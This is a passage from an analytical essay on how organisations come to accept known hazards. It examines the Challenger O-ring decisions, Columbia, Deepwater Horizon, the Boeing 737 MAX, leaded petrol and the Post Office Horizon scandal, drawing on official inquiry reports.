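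Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, recommended redesigning the joint in October 1977. He then wrote two memos, in January 1978 and January 1979, which his branch chief signed and sent to Marshall's chief engineer for the motor. In the second, he called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Commission found no reply to either memo, and no sign that Thiokol had received them.

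### A backup that existed when people needed it

NASA first justified flying with this joint by pointing to the second ring. In November 1980 it classed the joint as "1R", meaning that a total failure could destroy the shuttle but that there was a backup. In the same document, NASA admitted that nobody could verify that the backup would work once the booster reached about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure, because the joint would have opened by then.

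More tests in 1982 convinced Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the secondary ring, and in December they removed the R. According to the new entry, a leak could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. The change meant that the joint broke a NASA rule requiring such systems to survive one failure. Senior officials waived the rule in March 1983, a week before the sixth shuttle flight. Two NASA managers later told the Commission that the waiver was granted so that the flight could go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this.

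The backup ring remained part of the argument for flying even after NASA had ruled that it could not count on that ring. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle programme when NASA approved the waiver, testified that he had expected both rings to work except when the dimensions of the parts combined badly. Several NASA and Thiokol documents went on classifying the joint as 1R, the category for parts with a backup, for years. In February 1985, more than two years after the ruling, the highest-level review before a launch accepted damage to the primary ring partly because of "redundancy".

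### Flight by flight

The joints between the cases were known as field joints, because crews assembled them at the launch site. A similar joint held the nozzle at the bottom of the booster. After each flight, ships recovered the boosters from the sea and engineers took them apart. These were their most important findings:

| Launch | What engineers found | Why the shuttle kept flying |
|---|---|---|
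| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring in a field joint | Nobody raised it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion of up to 0.05 inches in a field joint, and damage in a nozzle joint | The calculated maximum was 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed primary rings in both boosters and heated a secondary ring for the first time | The exposure was brief and there was a backup ring |
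| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the secondary had lost 0.032 | A leak test at higher pressure would catch a ring that could not seal |
| October 1985 | Gas had passed primary rings in two field joints | Nobody raised it at the top-level review for the next flight |

The 1984 argument left a margin of less than 6 per cent between the worst erosion that Thiokol expected and the worst that it had shown a ring could survive. Later tests raised the survivable erosion to 0.125 inches, and officials began to speak of a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, objected to the term in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. Engineers build in a safety factor, he explains, so that a bridge can take more than its expected load without cracking. If a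 beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three; its design has failed, even though it is still standing. The designers had designed the O-rings not to erode, so any erosion meant that they had misunderstood the joint.

He also criticised the calculation behind the predicted maximum. Engineers had fitted a curve to scattered measurements, some twice as high as the curve and others half as high. Erosion twice as deep as predicted was therefore quite possible from this uncertainty alone.

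The 0.171 inches that one ring lost in April 1985 far exceeded the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, said the maximum applied only to a ring that had sealed. This one never had, he said, probably because it was faulty from the start and the leak test had missed it. Before each flight, crews pumped air into the space between the rings to see whether it escaped. At low pressure, the putty could hold the air in and hide a bad ring. A test at 200 pounds per square inch would blow through the putty and show whether the ring itself was sealing.

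The test blew holes in the putty, and at launch the holes focused jets of hot gas on the ring. On the nozzle joint, 12 per cent of flights had damage or leaks when crews tested at 50 pounds per square inch, 56 per cent at 100 and 88 per cent at 200. Mulloy and Thiokol's Brian Russell both told the Commission that they had known the test could contribute to the damage. There was a case for the higher pressure, since it was more important for a ring to seal than to stay unscorched. But NASA was relying on a test that made erosion more common while telling itself that erosion was under control.

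### The constraint that constrained nothing

Engineers opened the damaged nozzle joint in June 1985, and in July Mulloy put a "launch constraint" on the shuttle. According to a 1980 Marshall letter, such an open problem should hold up a launch until engineers had solved it or had enough reason to conclude it would not happen on the coming flight. Mulloy described a weaker requirement to the Commission. He thought he had to show at each review that the latest damage was within NASA's experience and that the earlier reasons for accepting it still held.

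The two versions lead to opposite decisions when damage is frequent. Under the 1980 definition, another eroded ring is a reason to stop, because it shows that the problem remains. Under Mulloy's, it can be reassuring if the damage is no worse than before. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row and considered it waived for Challenger as well. The top two levels of shuttle management did not know the constraint existed.

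By then NASA and Thiokol were also justifying flights by pointing to their work on a fix. In August 1985 the two organisations briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history of damage. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" and recommended speeding up the repair work, but concluded that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed the high-pressure leak test. Thiokol set up a task force the next day. On 1 October one of its managers, Robert Ebeling, began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that the group was being delayed "by every possible means". However well the task force was run, the next launch would still use the old joint.

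In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although the engineers were still looking for a solution. When Rogers asked Russell why he had recommended this, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Russell understood that a senior Marshall engineer wanted long-standing problems removed from the system. On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, Marshall's staff recorded the problem as closed, so the final reviews for Challenger listed no open constraint. Mulloy testified that the closure was a clerical error and that he had intended to keep the problem open.

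The test for an excuse at the plant with the broken tank alarm was whether people would change their decision if their reason for it turned out to be false. NASA and Thiokol had several chances to change their decision to keep flying. When tests cast doubt on the backup ring, managers said it would usually work. When a ring eroded beyond the maximum, they said the maximum had never applied to it. Some of these revisions may have been technically sound, and engineers are supposed to revise their explanations. But in over four years of damage, no finding led them to ground the shuttle until they had fixed the joint.

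### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest previous launch, in January 1985 with the rings at about 53°F (12°C), had produced the worst leakage past a primary ring in a field joint. Thiokol's engineers in Utah asked for a conference call with NASA's booster managers at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. The main discussion began at 8.45 p.m. Eastern time.

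Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described inspecting the boosters from the cold flight. Soot had got past the primary rings and turned the grease behind them jet black over long arcs of the joint. He explained that cold rubber is stiffer and would be slower to fill the gap. Thiokol had tested this the previous year by squeezing a ring between metal plates and then moving the plates apart. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. A booster joint has less than a second to seal. Because the joint would be opening, the longer the primary ring took to seal, the less likely the secondary ring was to work if the primary failed.

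Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, then recommended against launching if the rings were colder than 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, supported Lund when Mulloy asked for his view.

The NASA managers disputed the evidence. One participant pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring in October 1985, on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse, but he had no figures to prove that temperature was the cause. Mulloy argued that rings had sealed at 30°F in a test rig. He objected to creating a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and said that a 53°F limit might keep them from launching until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said that he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it.

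Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and Thiokol's people talked among themselves for about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went on arguing, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of the soot. According to Boisjoly's testimony to the Commission, they stopped when it became clear nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives, including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch.

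They gave two reasons. The first was that a ring with 0.125 inches cut out of it had sealed in a test. They described that cut as three times the worst previous erosion, but the worst on record in a field joint was 0.053 inches, so the ratio was about 2.4. The second was that if the primary ring failed, the secondary ring would be in position to seal. Mason said the test result had not come across clearly earlier in the evening, but the result was old. Thiokol had already cited it to justify a lighter booster case that first flew in April 1983. The argument about the secondary ring was even older.

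Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

### Proving that it would fail

Lund attributed his change of mind to a reversed burden of proof. He told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that evening it had to prove to Marshall that it was not ready. He did not notice the switch until several days later. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

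The engineers did not have enough evidence to prove that the joints would fail. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly at the hearings that five of the joints held even on Challenger's last flight, so a claim to have proved that all of them would fail would have been wrong. The engineers could show only that the risk was higher by an unknown amount. That would have been enough to stop the launch if NASA had required proof of safety.

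Existing records could have given the engineers a stronger case against launching Challenger. The night before the launch, managers looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern, because damage had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The Commission later added the flights without damage. Only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had heat damage or leakage in a field joint, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below.

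That comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of temperature, because all four cool flights took place after NASA had raised the leak-test pressure on the field joints. But the pattern remains if we count only the 15 flights from February 1984 onwards. All four cool flights had damage, compared with two of the 11 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cool flights would be among the six damaged ones would be about 1 in 90. The Commission chose the temperature cutoff after seeing the results, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. Even so, it was a good reason not to launch at a temperature more than 20 degrees below anything NASA had tried.

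The people with the authority to stop the countdown heard none of this. Mulloy spoke by telephone that night to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the argument about the O-rings. Mulloy later testified that the argument was for his own level of management to resolve, and that they had done so without breaking any launch rule. Aldrich, the launch director and the head of space flight at headquarters all said that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director added, with hindsight, that he would not have launched if he had known.

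### One in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand

Feynman asked people at NASA how likely they thought it was that a flight would end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers put the risk at roughly 1 in 100, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The engineers' estimate was close to the failure rate of other rockets. A NASA range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that mature designs and careful inspection might bring this below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant the chance was close to 1 or ought to be.

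The engineers also disagreed among themselves. Those at the manufacturer put the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 10,000, while those at Marshall put it at 1 in 300. By the time NASA retired the shuttles in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39 per cent. If it had been 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance would have been less than one in a million. NASA modified the shuttles over the years, so we can't work out the exact risk of any one flight, but the record effectively rules out the managers' figure.

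Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' confidence. They may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep their funding, or they may have believed the number because they had so little contact with their engineers. People who have studied Challenger since then disagree in much the same way.

### Pressure or sincere belief

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against the views of their engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly testified that he thought management was under a lot of pressure to launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, argued for a delay while his colleagues in Utah were off the line, and again after they changed their recommendation. He told the NASA managers that he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. Diane Vaughan,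 by contrast, thinks the managers sincerely believed the risk was acceptable and made their mistake while following their organisation's rules.

*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission as finding that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. That leaves open whether they did know, and only actual knowledge would fit amoral calculation. A manager who merely should have known may have been careless, or misled by a bad method, without weighing lives against a schedule.

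The documents contain plenty of evidence of pressure. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned in a memo that Thiokol might lose the booster contract if it did not solve the problem soon. Until 27 January, Lund had never heard Marshall argue for flying the way it did that day. But Mason, who had an obvious interest in playing down the pressure, testified that the remarks about April and being "appalled" made little difference to his own thinking and probably affected the engineers more.

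But pressure to launch is not evidence that managers expected a disaster. Losing a shuttle would hurt both NASA and Thiokol far more than a postponement, so a manager weighing the two would launch only if he thought a loss was very unlikely. The question is still why he thought so.

The same documents also contain evidence for Vaughan's view, including much that a cynical manager would have avoided. Mulloy himself imposed the launch constraint. After the cold flight of January 1985, he sent an urgent message ordering a review of every case of O-ring erosion. Hardy would not launch without the contractor's agreement. NASA stated plainly in its own paperwork that a leaking joint could kill the crew. Boisjoly, too, had accepted flights in normal temperatures, and he brought a chart to the conference explaining why.

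But the managers were less consistent than her explanation suggests. For a year they had accepted damaged rings because the damage was within their experience. On 27 January Thiokol's engineers applied the same principle to temperature and recommended staying above 53°F, the coldest in their experience. This time Mulloy and Hardy were not convinced. They had some reason for doubt, since rings had sealed in colder tests and had also leaked in warm weather. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported their explanation that the engineers' data "didn't hold together". But nobody had required such consistent data before accepting the erosion. This looks like the motivated reasoning that Ziva Kunda described.

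McDonald's argument with Mulloy shows how a rule can serve the same purpose. McDonald said he understood the booster to be qualified only between 40°F and 90°F. Mulloy replied that those limits applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. He had apparently read the requirement correctly. But the propellant was so large and well insulated that, as McDonald pointed out, it would stay warm for hours even in far colder weather, while the rings froze. Mulloy was following the rule, as Vaughan would expect, and it let him set aside the warning.

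Neither explanation accounts well for how managers treated the backup ring. If they were responding only to pressure, it is odd that they formally declared the backup unreliable, which meant extra paperwork and a waiver. If they were following NASA's rules, they should have stopped relying on it after that. They seem to have believed both that the backup was unreliable and that they could rely on it, and to have used whichever belief suited the occasion.

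Standards at NASA slipped in some places and held in others. Feynman found the same gradual loosening in the certification of the main engines, but not in the shuttle's computer software. A separate group tested the software the way a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious. The programmers worked for the same agency and towards the same launch dates, so neither schedule pressure nor a NASA-wide culture can fully explain why standards slipped elsewhere.

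We can't know from the record what Lund was thinking during the half-hour caucus. The line was muted, and the only accounts of the conversation come from people who testified after the seven deaths. His account of the reversed burden of proof is believable, but it also makes his decision easier to forgive. We can be more confident that the reasons available to him were ones NASA and Thiokol had used for years.

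### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam the size of a briefcase had come off the external fuel tank during the launch 16 days earlier and hit the front edge of the left wing. The damage let hot gas into the wing during re-entry.

Feynman had described in 1986 how a safety problem can come to be treated as a maintenance problem. Inspectors had found cracks in the turbine blades of the shuttle's main engines. The Federal Aviation Administration would have counted a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA decided to count only blades that broke completely. It reasoned that cracks grew slowly, so crews could replace cracked blades between flights. Feynman accepted that this might be true, but asked how anyone knew that a crack would always grow slowly enough.

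The same thing happened with the foam on the shuttle's fuel tank. The shuttle's original requirements did not allow debris from the tank to hit it, but foam came off on many flights and dented the heat-resistant tiles. Each time, the shuttle landed safely and crews repaired the tiles. Managers came to see foam damage as a repair to schedule before the next launch. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. It came from the same part of the tank as the piece that later hit Columbia, and NASA launched another shuttle the following month. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a "pattern of acceptance" throughout the organisation, without enough engineering evidence to justify it.

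Engineers can learn little about the worst damage foam can do by repairing tiles between flights. A foam strike can leave a small dent or a hole in the wing, depending on the size of the piece and where it hits. From the safe landings, NASA learned mostly about small pieces hitting tiles.

Engineers noticed the strike while Columbia was in orbit and asked for satellite or ground-based pictures of the wing. *Columbia Breaks Apart on Re-entry*, a brief summary of the case on bad.technology, recounts that NASA's managers turned the request down. Without a picture, the engineers could hardly prove that the wing had a hole in it. They were in much the same position as Boisjoly, who had spent months trying to get more data on cold O-rings and was told the night before the launch that he did not have enough.

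The refusal is hard to explain as amoral calculation, because a few pictures would have been a very small expense compared with the loss of a shuttle and its crew. It makes more sense if the managers already thought of foam as a matter for the repair crews and saw nothing to gain from looking. Some of them may also have preferred not to find a problem that might disrupt the mission. The refusal alone does not show which of these motives they had.

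Schedule pressure had also returned. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) records that the shuttle programme lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade, while NASA pushed to deliver a section of the International Space Station by a fixed date. In September 2001 a senior official had testified that improvements had reduced the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. The Board found that by the eve of the accident NASA had resumed several of its pre-Challenger practices, including too little concern about departures from expected performance and a safety organisation that stayed silent. The Board concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam".

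Board member Steven Wallace told reporters that the problem "didn't get fixed last time," according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*. NASA had fixed the booster joint and flown 87 missions since Challenger, but it still treated a safe landing as a reason to accept the same fault again.

The chapter of the Board's report that compares the two accidents is not independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory, because she largely wrote it, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). The second accident is better evidence. NASA had appointed new directors at its main space flight centres after Challenger, and Columbia's fault was in a different part of the shuttle, so it is hard to blame both accidents on the character of the few managers who took part in the 1986 conference call.

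## Official inquiries into four other disasters

Challenger and Columbia were both NASA shuttles, so the way managers came to accept damage could have been peculiar to that agency. Inquiries into four other disasters, involving an oil rig, an airliner, a fuel additive and an accounting system, allow a wider comparison. In each case, people had some standard to follow and some warning, and gave a reason for carrying on.

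### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven men died, and the largest offshore oil spill in American history followed. BP was in charge of the Macondo well, and Transocean supplied the rig and most of its crew. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reconstructs the evening almost minute by minute.

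The rig had finished drilling and was about to leave. Until another rig came to complete the well, cement at the bottom had to keep the oil and gas out. The crew ran three kinds of test that day, but only the last, the negative pressure test, checked that cement. The weight of the heavy drilling mud had been holding the oil and gas back. For the test, the crew replaced some of the mud with lighter seawater, let off the remaining pressure and closed the well. The pressure would then stay at zero and nothing would flow, unless oil and gas were leaking in past the cement.

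This standard was clear in principle, but almost nobody had written it down. Federal regulators did not require the test, and neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for it. The instructions for Macondo gave no expected pressures and no criteria for passing. Robert Kaluza, one of the two BP well site leaders on duty that day, later admitted that they hadn't talked about what to do if the test failed.

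The crew could measure the pressure through the drill pipe or through a narrower pipe called the kill line. Both led to the same space, so they should have given the same reading. These were the results, in pounds per square inch (psi):

| Time | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Just before 5 p.m. | Let off pressure through the drill pipe | It fell only to 260, then rose to 1,262 |
| About 5.25 p.m. | Tightened a leaking seal and tried again | It fell to 0, then rose to at least 773 |
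| Shortly before 6 p.m. | Let off pressure through the kill line | The drill pipe fell to about 0, then rose to 1,400 |
| From about 7.15 p.m. | Watched the kill line for 30 minutes | The kill line stayed at 0 and the drill pipe at 1,400 |

The leaking seal could have explained the first rise, but not the later ones. The second attempt released about 15 barrels of fluid. A simple calculation, which nobody had done, would have predicted three to five. Later analysis showed that 1,400 psi was roughly what the crew would have seen with no cement in the well.

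According to the BP men who were there, Jason Anderson, a Transocean supervisor, attributed the reading to a "bladder effect". He said heavy mud above the rubber seal was pushing down on it and passing the pressure into the well below. He told them "this happens all the time", and the driller, Dewey Revette, apparently agreed. Every industry expert the Chief Counsel's team consulted said no such effect exists. Even if it did, the pressure would have disappeared once the crew released it.

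BP's well site leaders, Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, were responsible for the decision. Vidrine kept talking about the 1,400 psi for so long that the crew found it "humorous". He insisted on a new test through the kill line, and when that gave zero, everyone accepted that the well was sound. But the zero reading did not justify dismissing the 1,400 psi, because a blocked kill line would also have given zero, and a sound well could not have kept the drill pipe at that pressure.

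A blockage was quite likely. To separate the mud from the seawater, the crew had pumped in 454 barrels of leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock, more than twice the usual volume of separating fluid. BP chose this material because, once it had been through the well, it could legally be dumped overboard, which avoided paying to ship it ashore as hazardous waste. The supplier had warned that it might congeal in narrow passages, and some of it had leaked down to where the kill line joined the well.

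By about 8 p.m. the men had accepted the test and begun to remove more of the mud. Just before nine, Vidrine told a BP engineer in Houston that they had resolved a problem with the test. The rig exploded within the hour. The National Academies also traced the accident to the decision to go ahead despite several test results showing that the cement had failed.

The men could have pumped the stray material out of the way and repeated the test, or asked the engineers ashore whether the bladder effect was real. The Chief Counsel's team concluded that the men had assumed from the start that the cement was good, and had kept testing and proposing explanations until they convinced themselves it was. This is close to what Ziva Kunda meant by motivated reasoning, and it makes the bladder effect an excuse. But much of it was honest error too. Transocean did not train its crews to interpret the test,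 and a week after the explosion Kaluza was still calling the results "rock solid".

It is hard to believe that men standing on top of the well were making an amoral calculation. Anderson and Revette both died. Their deaths also weaken the evidence about who said what, because they were the people best placed to contradict the accounts of the bladder effect. Those accounts agree with one another, but they come from BP employees, and BP was disputing responsibility with Transocean. Kaluza and Vidrine declined to speak to the investigators, who had to work from BP's notes of its own interviews.

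This excuse had its effect within a few hours, but earlier decisions had made the test much more important. BP changed its plan for leaving the well at least four times in the last nine days without any formal risk analysis. When an engineer on the rig proposed by email to remove mud to an unusual depth before adding a second plug, a colleague ashore answered, "Seems ok to me." Some of the changes may have made sense individually. Together they left the cement at the bottom as the only physical barrier in the well while the crew removed the mud, and BP never told the crew how much now depended on one test. Rasmussen's model of defences given up one by one fits these decisions well.

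### Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure led the main American political inquiry and published its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, in 2020. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, so its judgements of blame need some caution, but much of its evidence consists of Boeing's own documents.

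The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move the horizontal tail to push the nose back down. In the first design, MCAS worked only at high speed, and only when it detected both a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a strong g-force. It could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time.

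In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. At low speed the tail has to move further to have the same effect, so engineers let MCAS move it up to 2.5 degrees. They also dropped the g-force condition, because g-forces are small in slow flight. MCAS now depended on a single sensor measuring the angle of the air, although the aircraft carried two. If a pilot corrected the movement and the sensor was still wrong, MCAS could push the nose down again a few seconds later. Each change solved an engineering problem, but together they made MCAS much more powerful and allowed one broken sensor to set it off.

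American certification rules require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Boeing reasoned that an unwanted activation of MCAS would not be catastrophic, because pilots would recognise a runaway tail within about four seconds and follow an existing checklist. But in a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and described the outcome as catastrophic. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. According to AirInsight's (2020) summary of the committee's findings, Boeing handled such internal concerns inadequately or dismissed them.

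Boeing had commercial reasons not to tell pilots that MCAS existed, even if it was relying on them to catch a failure. It wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that training turned out to be necessary. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, describing MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, Mark Forkner, asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, thinking that MCAS worked only in rare high-speed conditions.

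Boeing could answer that pilots needed to recognise only that the tail was moving by itself, not why. But an MCAS failure did not look like the simple case on the checklist, because the tail moved, stopped and moved again while the faulty sensor set off other warnings in the cockpit.

Forkner's messages show when a mistake stopped being innocent. In November 2016 he discovered in a simulator that MCAS now worked at low speed, and told a colleague that he had "unknowingly" lied to the regulators. He did not correct what he had told them, and two months later he asked the FAA again to keep MCAS out of the manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted in a criminal settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud the following year, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him. Boeing's admission establishes that there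 was deception, but the acquittal leaves open how far Forkner was personally guilty.

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a "culture of concealment" among the committee's five themes, along with production pressure from competition with the Airbus A320neo. Two other themes were that the FAA let Boeing employees do part of its certification work, which gave them divided loyalties, and that Boeing had too much influence over the officials who were supposed to supervise it.

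After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to deal with the fault and kept the aircraft flying while Boeing changed the software. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a software change the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. This looks like plain calculation, because officials had estimated the danger and accepted it for a time.

But the same figure suggested that they could safely wait. It covered a fleet that would eventually reach about 4,800 aircraft. If each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. The roughly 300 aircraft in service would together fly a little over 100 such years before March 2019, so the chance of another crash by then would be only about 1 per cent.

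The weak point in the FAA's calculation was its assumption that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly. By the time of the first crash, the whole fleet had flown for about 150 aircraft-years. One accident in 150 aircraft-years is about 60 times worse than one in 9,600. A single crash can't establish a rate, but a gap that large was a reason to doubt the assumption before relying on it. Like Boeing's earlier reasoning, the FAA's decision depended on pilots reacting in time.

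On 12 March 2019, two days after the second crash, the FAA said its review so far provided no basis for grounding the MAX. China and several other countries had already grounded it and wanted evidence that it was safe before letting it fly again. The FAA waited for evidence that the aircraft was dangerous, and grounded it the next day, when new flight data showed similarities between the two crashes.

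### Leaded petrol

The FAA reversed the burden of proof for a few days, but an official inquiry into leaded petrol helped to reverse it for about half a century.

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Knocking, which happens when fuel burns at the wrong moment, wastes power and can damage the engine. Midgley worked for Charles Kettering, the company's head of research. Doctors already knew a great deal about lead poisoning, and weeks earlier an international labour conference in Geneva had agreed to restrict lead in paint. But no American law limited lead in fuel. Medical knowledge was the standard that leaded petrol violated, and no regulator had the job of applying it.

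Scientists in the U.S. Public Health Service warned in 1922 that lead from exhausts could threaten public health. When the Surgeon General, who led the service, asked about this, Midgley replied that the company had considered the question seriously but had no experimental data. He still predicted that an average street would contain too little lead to detect. Weeks later he went to Florida to recover from lead poisoning. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

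In October 1924 five workers died of poisoning at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey, which was making tetraethyl lead, and about 35 others fell ill. Some of them hallucinated and became violent. The company suggested early on that the men had probably gone insane from working too hard. On 30 October Midgley met reporters in New York, washed his hands in tetraethyl lead and breathed its vapour for about a minute. He said he could do this every day without harm. New York City, New Jersey and several other places banned leaded petrol.

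The companies' better argument was that factory workers handled the concentrated liquid, while motorists encountered it only after it had been diluted more than a thousand times. That was a sensible distinction, and the companies improved precautions in the factories. But critics were mainly worried about exhaust. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, expected lead from exhaust to build up in people so gradually that the public would not notice. The Bayway deaths became a decoy in Barry Turner's sense, because they drew attention away from the streets and toward the factories.

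The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925, and the company selling leaded gasoline suspended sales beforehand. NASA never paused in this way over the O-rings before Challenger. Kettering defended the fuel as a way to get more from each barrel of oil and treated the deaths as a manufacturing problem. Frank Howard, speaking for the industry, called tetraethyl lead an apparent "gift of God" and argued that fears about what might happen were no reason to give it up.

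Robert Kehoe, the industry's medical adviser, said the companies would stop selling the fuel if anyone could show an actual danger to the public, but not because of an opinion. Critics such as Alice Hamilton, a specialist in industrial disease, thought that people who wanted to spread a known poison should have to show that it was safe. Kehoe's rule has some appeal, because almost any invention could be harmful and none can be proved completely safe. But lead was already known to be poisonous, and the slow harm that critics feared could not appear in a study until long after the fuel was in general use.

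The Surgeon General then appointed a committee, which had about seven months to investigate. It examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers in Ohio, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for prohibiting leaded petrol. But it also warned that longer exposure and wider use might cause disease it had been unable to detect, and it recommended that the government continue the research. Sales resumed that year, but the government did not fund the studies. For about four decades, most of the research came from Kehoe's laboratory, which the lead and car industries paid for.

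The committee had therefore granted something like a justified exception, on condition that somebody kept checking. The government let that condition lapse, and the companies kept selling leaded petrol. The United States began to remove lead from petrol in the 1970s, and by about 1990 the average level of lead in Americans' blood had fallen by more than three-quarters. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

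Among the people who accepted the risk, the committee's members came closest to making an honest mistake. Midgley is harder to judge. He exposed himself to the liquid, so he probably did not think brief contact was deadly, but he had been ill from lead the year before and knew that his demonstration did not test long exposure. He also claimed in 1925 that science knew of no other substance that could prevent knocking, although he had worked on petrol mixed with alcohol, which did. Lead had a practical advantage, because an engine needed much less of it than alcohol, but it was also far easier for General Motors to control and profit from. If the lack of an alternative had been Midgley's real reason for accepting the risk, his work on alcohol should have made him hesitate.

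### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 Britain's Post Office introduced Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu. The software was faulty, but the Post Office relied on it to accuse sub-postmasters, the mostly self-employed people who ran its branches, of stealing. It held them responsible for money missing from their accounts. In England and Wales the Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself, so it had a prosecutor's duty to disclose evidence that might help the accused.

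The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that many junior and senior employees "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that Horizon could show gains and losses that did not exist. Williams found that the Post Office nonetheless "maintained the fiction" that Horizon's data was always accurate. Like the Challenger inquiry, he left open whether the employees actually knew.

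The Post Office usually dismissed complaints on the grounds that Horizon was "robust", since it handled enormous numbers of transactions for thousands of branches without trouble. That may have been true, but it was weak evidence about what caused an individual shortfall. Suppose the software creates a false loss in only one branch in a thousand each year. In a network of 12,000 branches, that is 12 innocent people a year, or 180 over 15 years. They would make up far more than one in a thousand of the people investigators met, because investigators visited branches where money seemed to be missing. Sub-postmasters who telephoned for help have also testified that staff told them nobody else had the problem, so each of the 180 would have seemed to be a special case.

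The law made the excuse stronger. From 2000, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence about Horizon, and sub-postmasters usually had no way to get it. Each conviction, and each guilty plea from someone hoping to avoid prison, then seemed to confirm that Horizon was right, much as each week without an accident at the plant with the broken tank alarm had seemed to confirm that it was safe to carry on.

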